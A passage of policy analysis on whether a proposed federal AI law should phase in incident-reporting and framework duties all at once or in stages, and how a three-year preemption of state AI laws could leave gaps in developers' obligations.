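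The staged rule requires more of the regulator, which would need people to read incident reports within three months. Many data protection authorities were still recruiting a year after the GDPR's deadline. Lobbyists would also have more dates to try to move. Congress could limit both problems by building on California's reporting system and by keeping the power to move dates for itself instead of giving it to the regulator. The SEC moved the Section 404 dates six times without needing a vote in Congress.

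The choice between a uniform and a staged rule is more urgent because the Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most. If Congress combined the ban with a uniform 24-month rule, developers could spend two of the three years with fewer legal duties than they have now. The staged rule would leave gaps of three months for incident reports and six months for frameworks. Congress could close even these gaps by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one replaces it.
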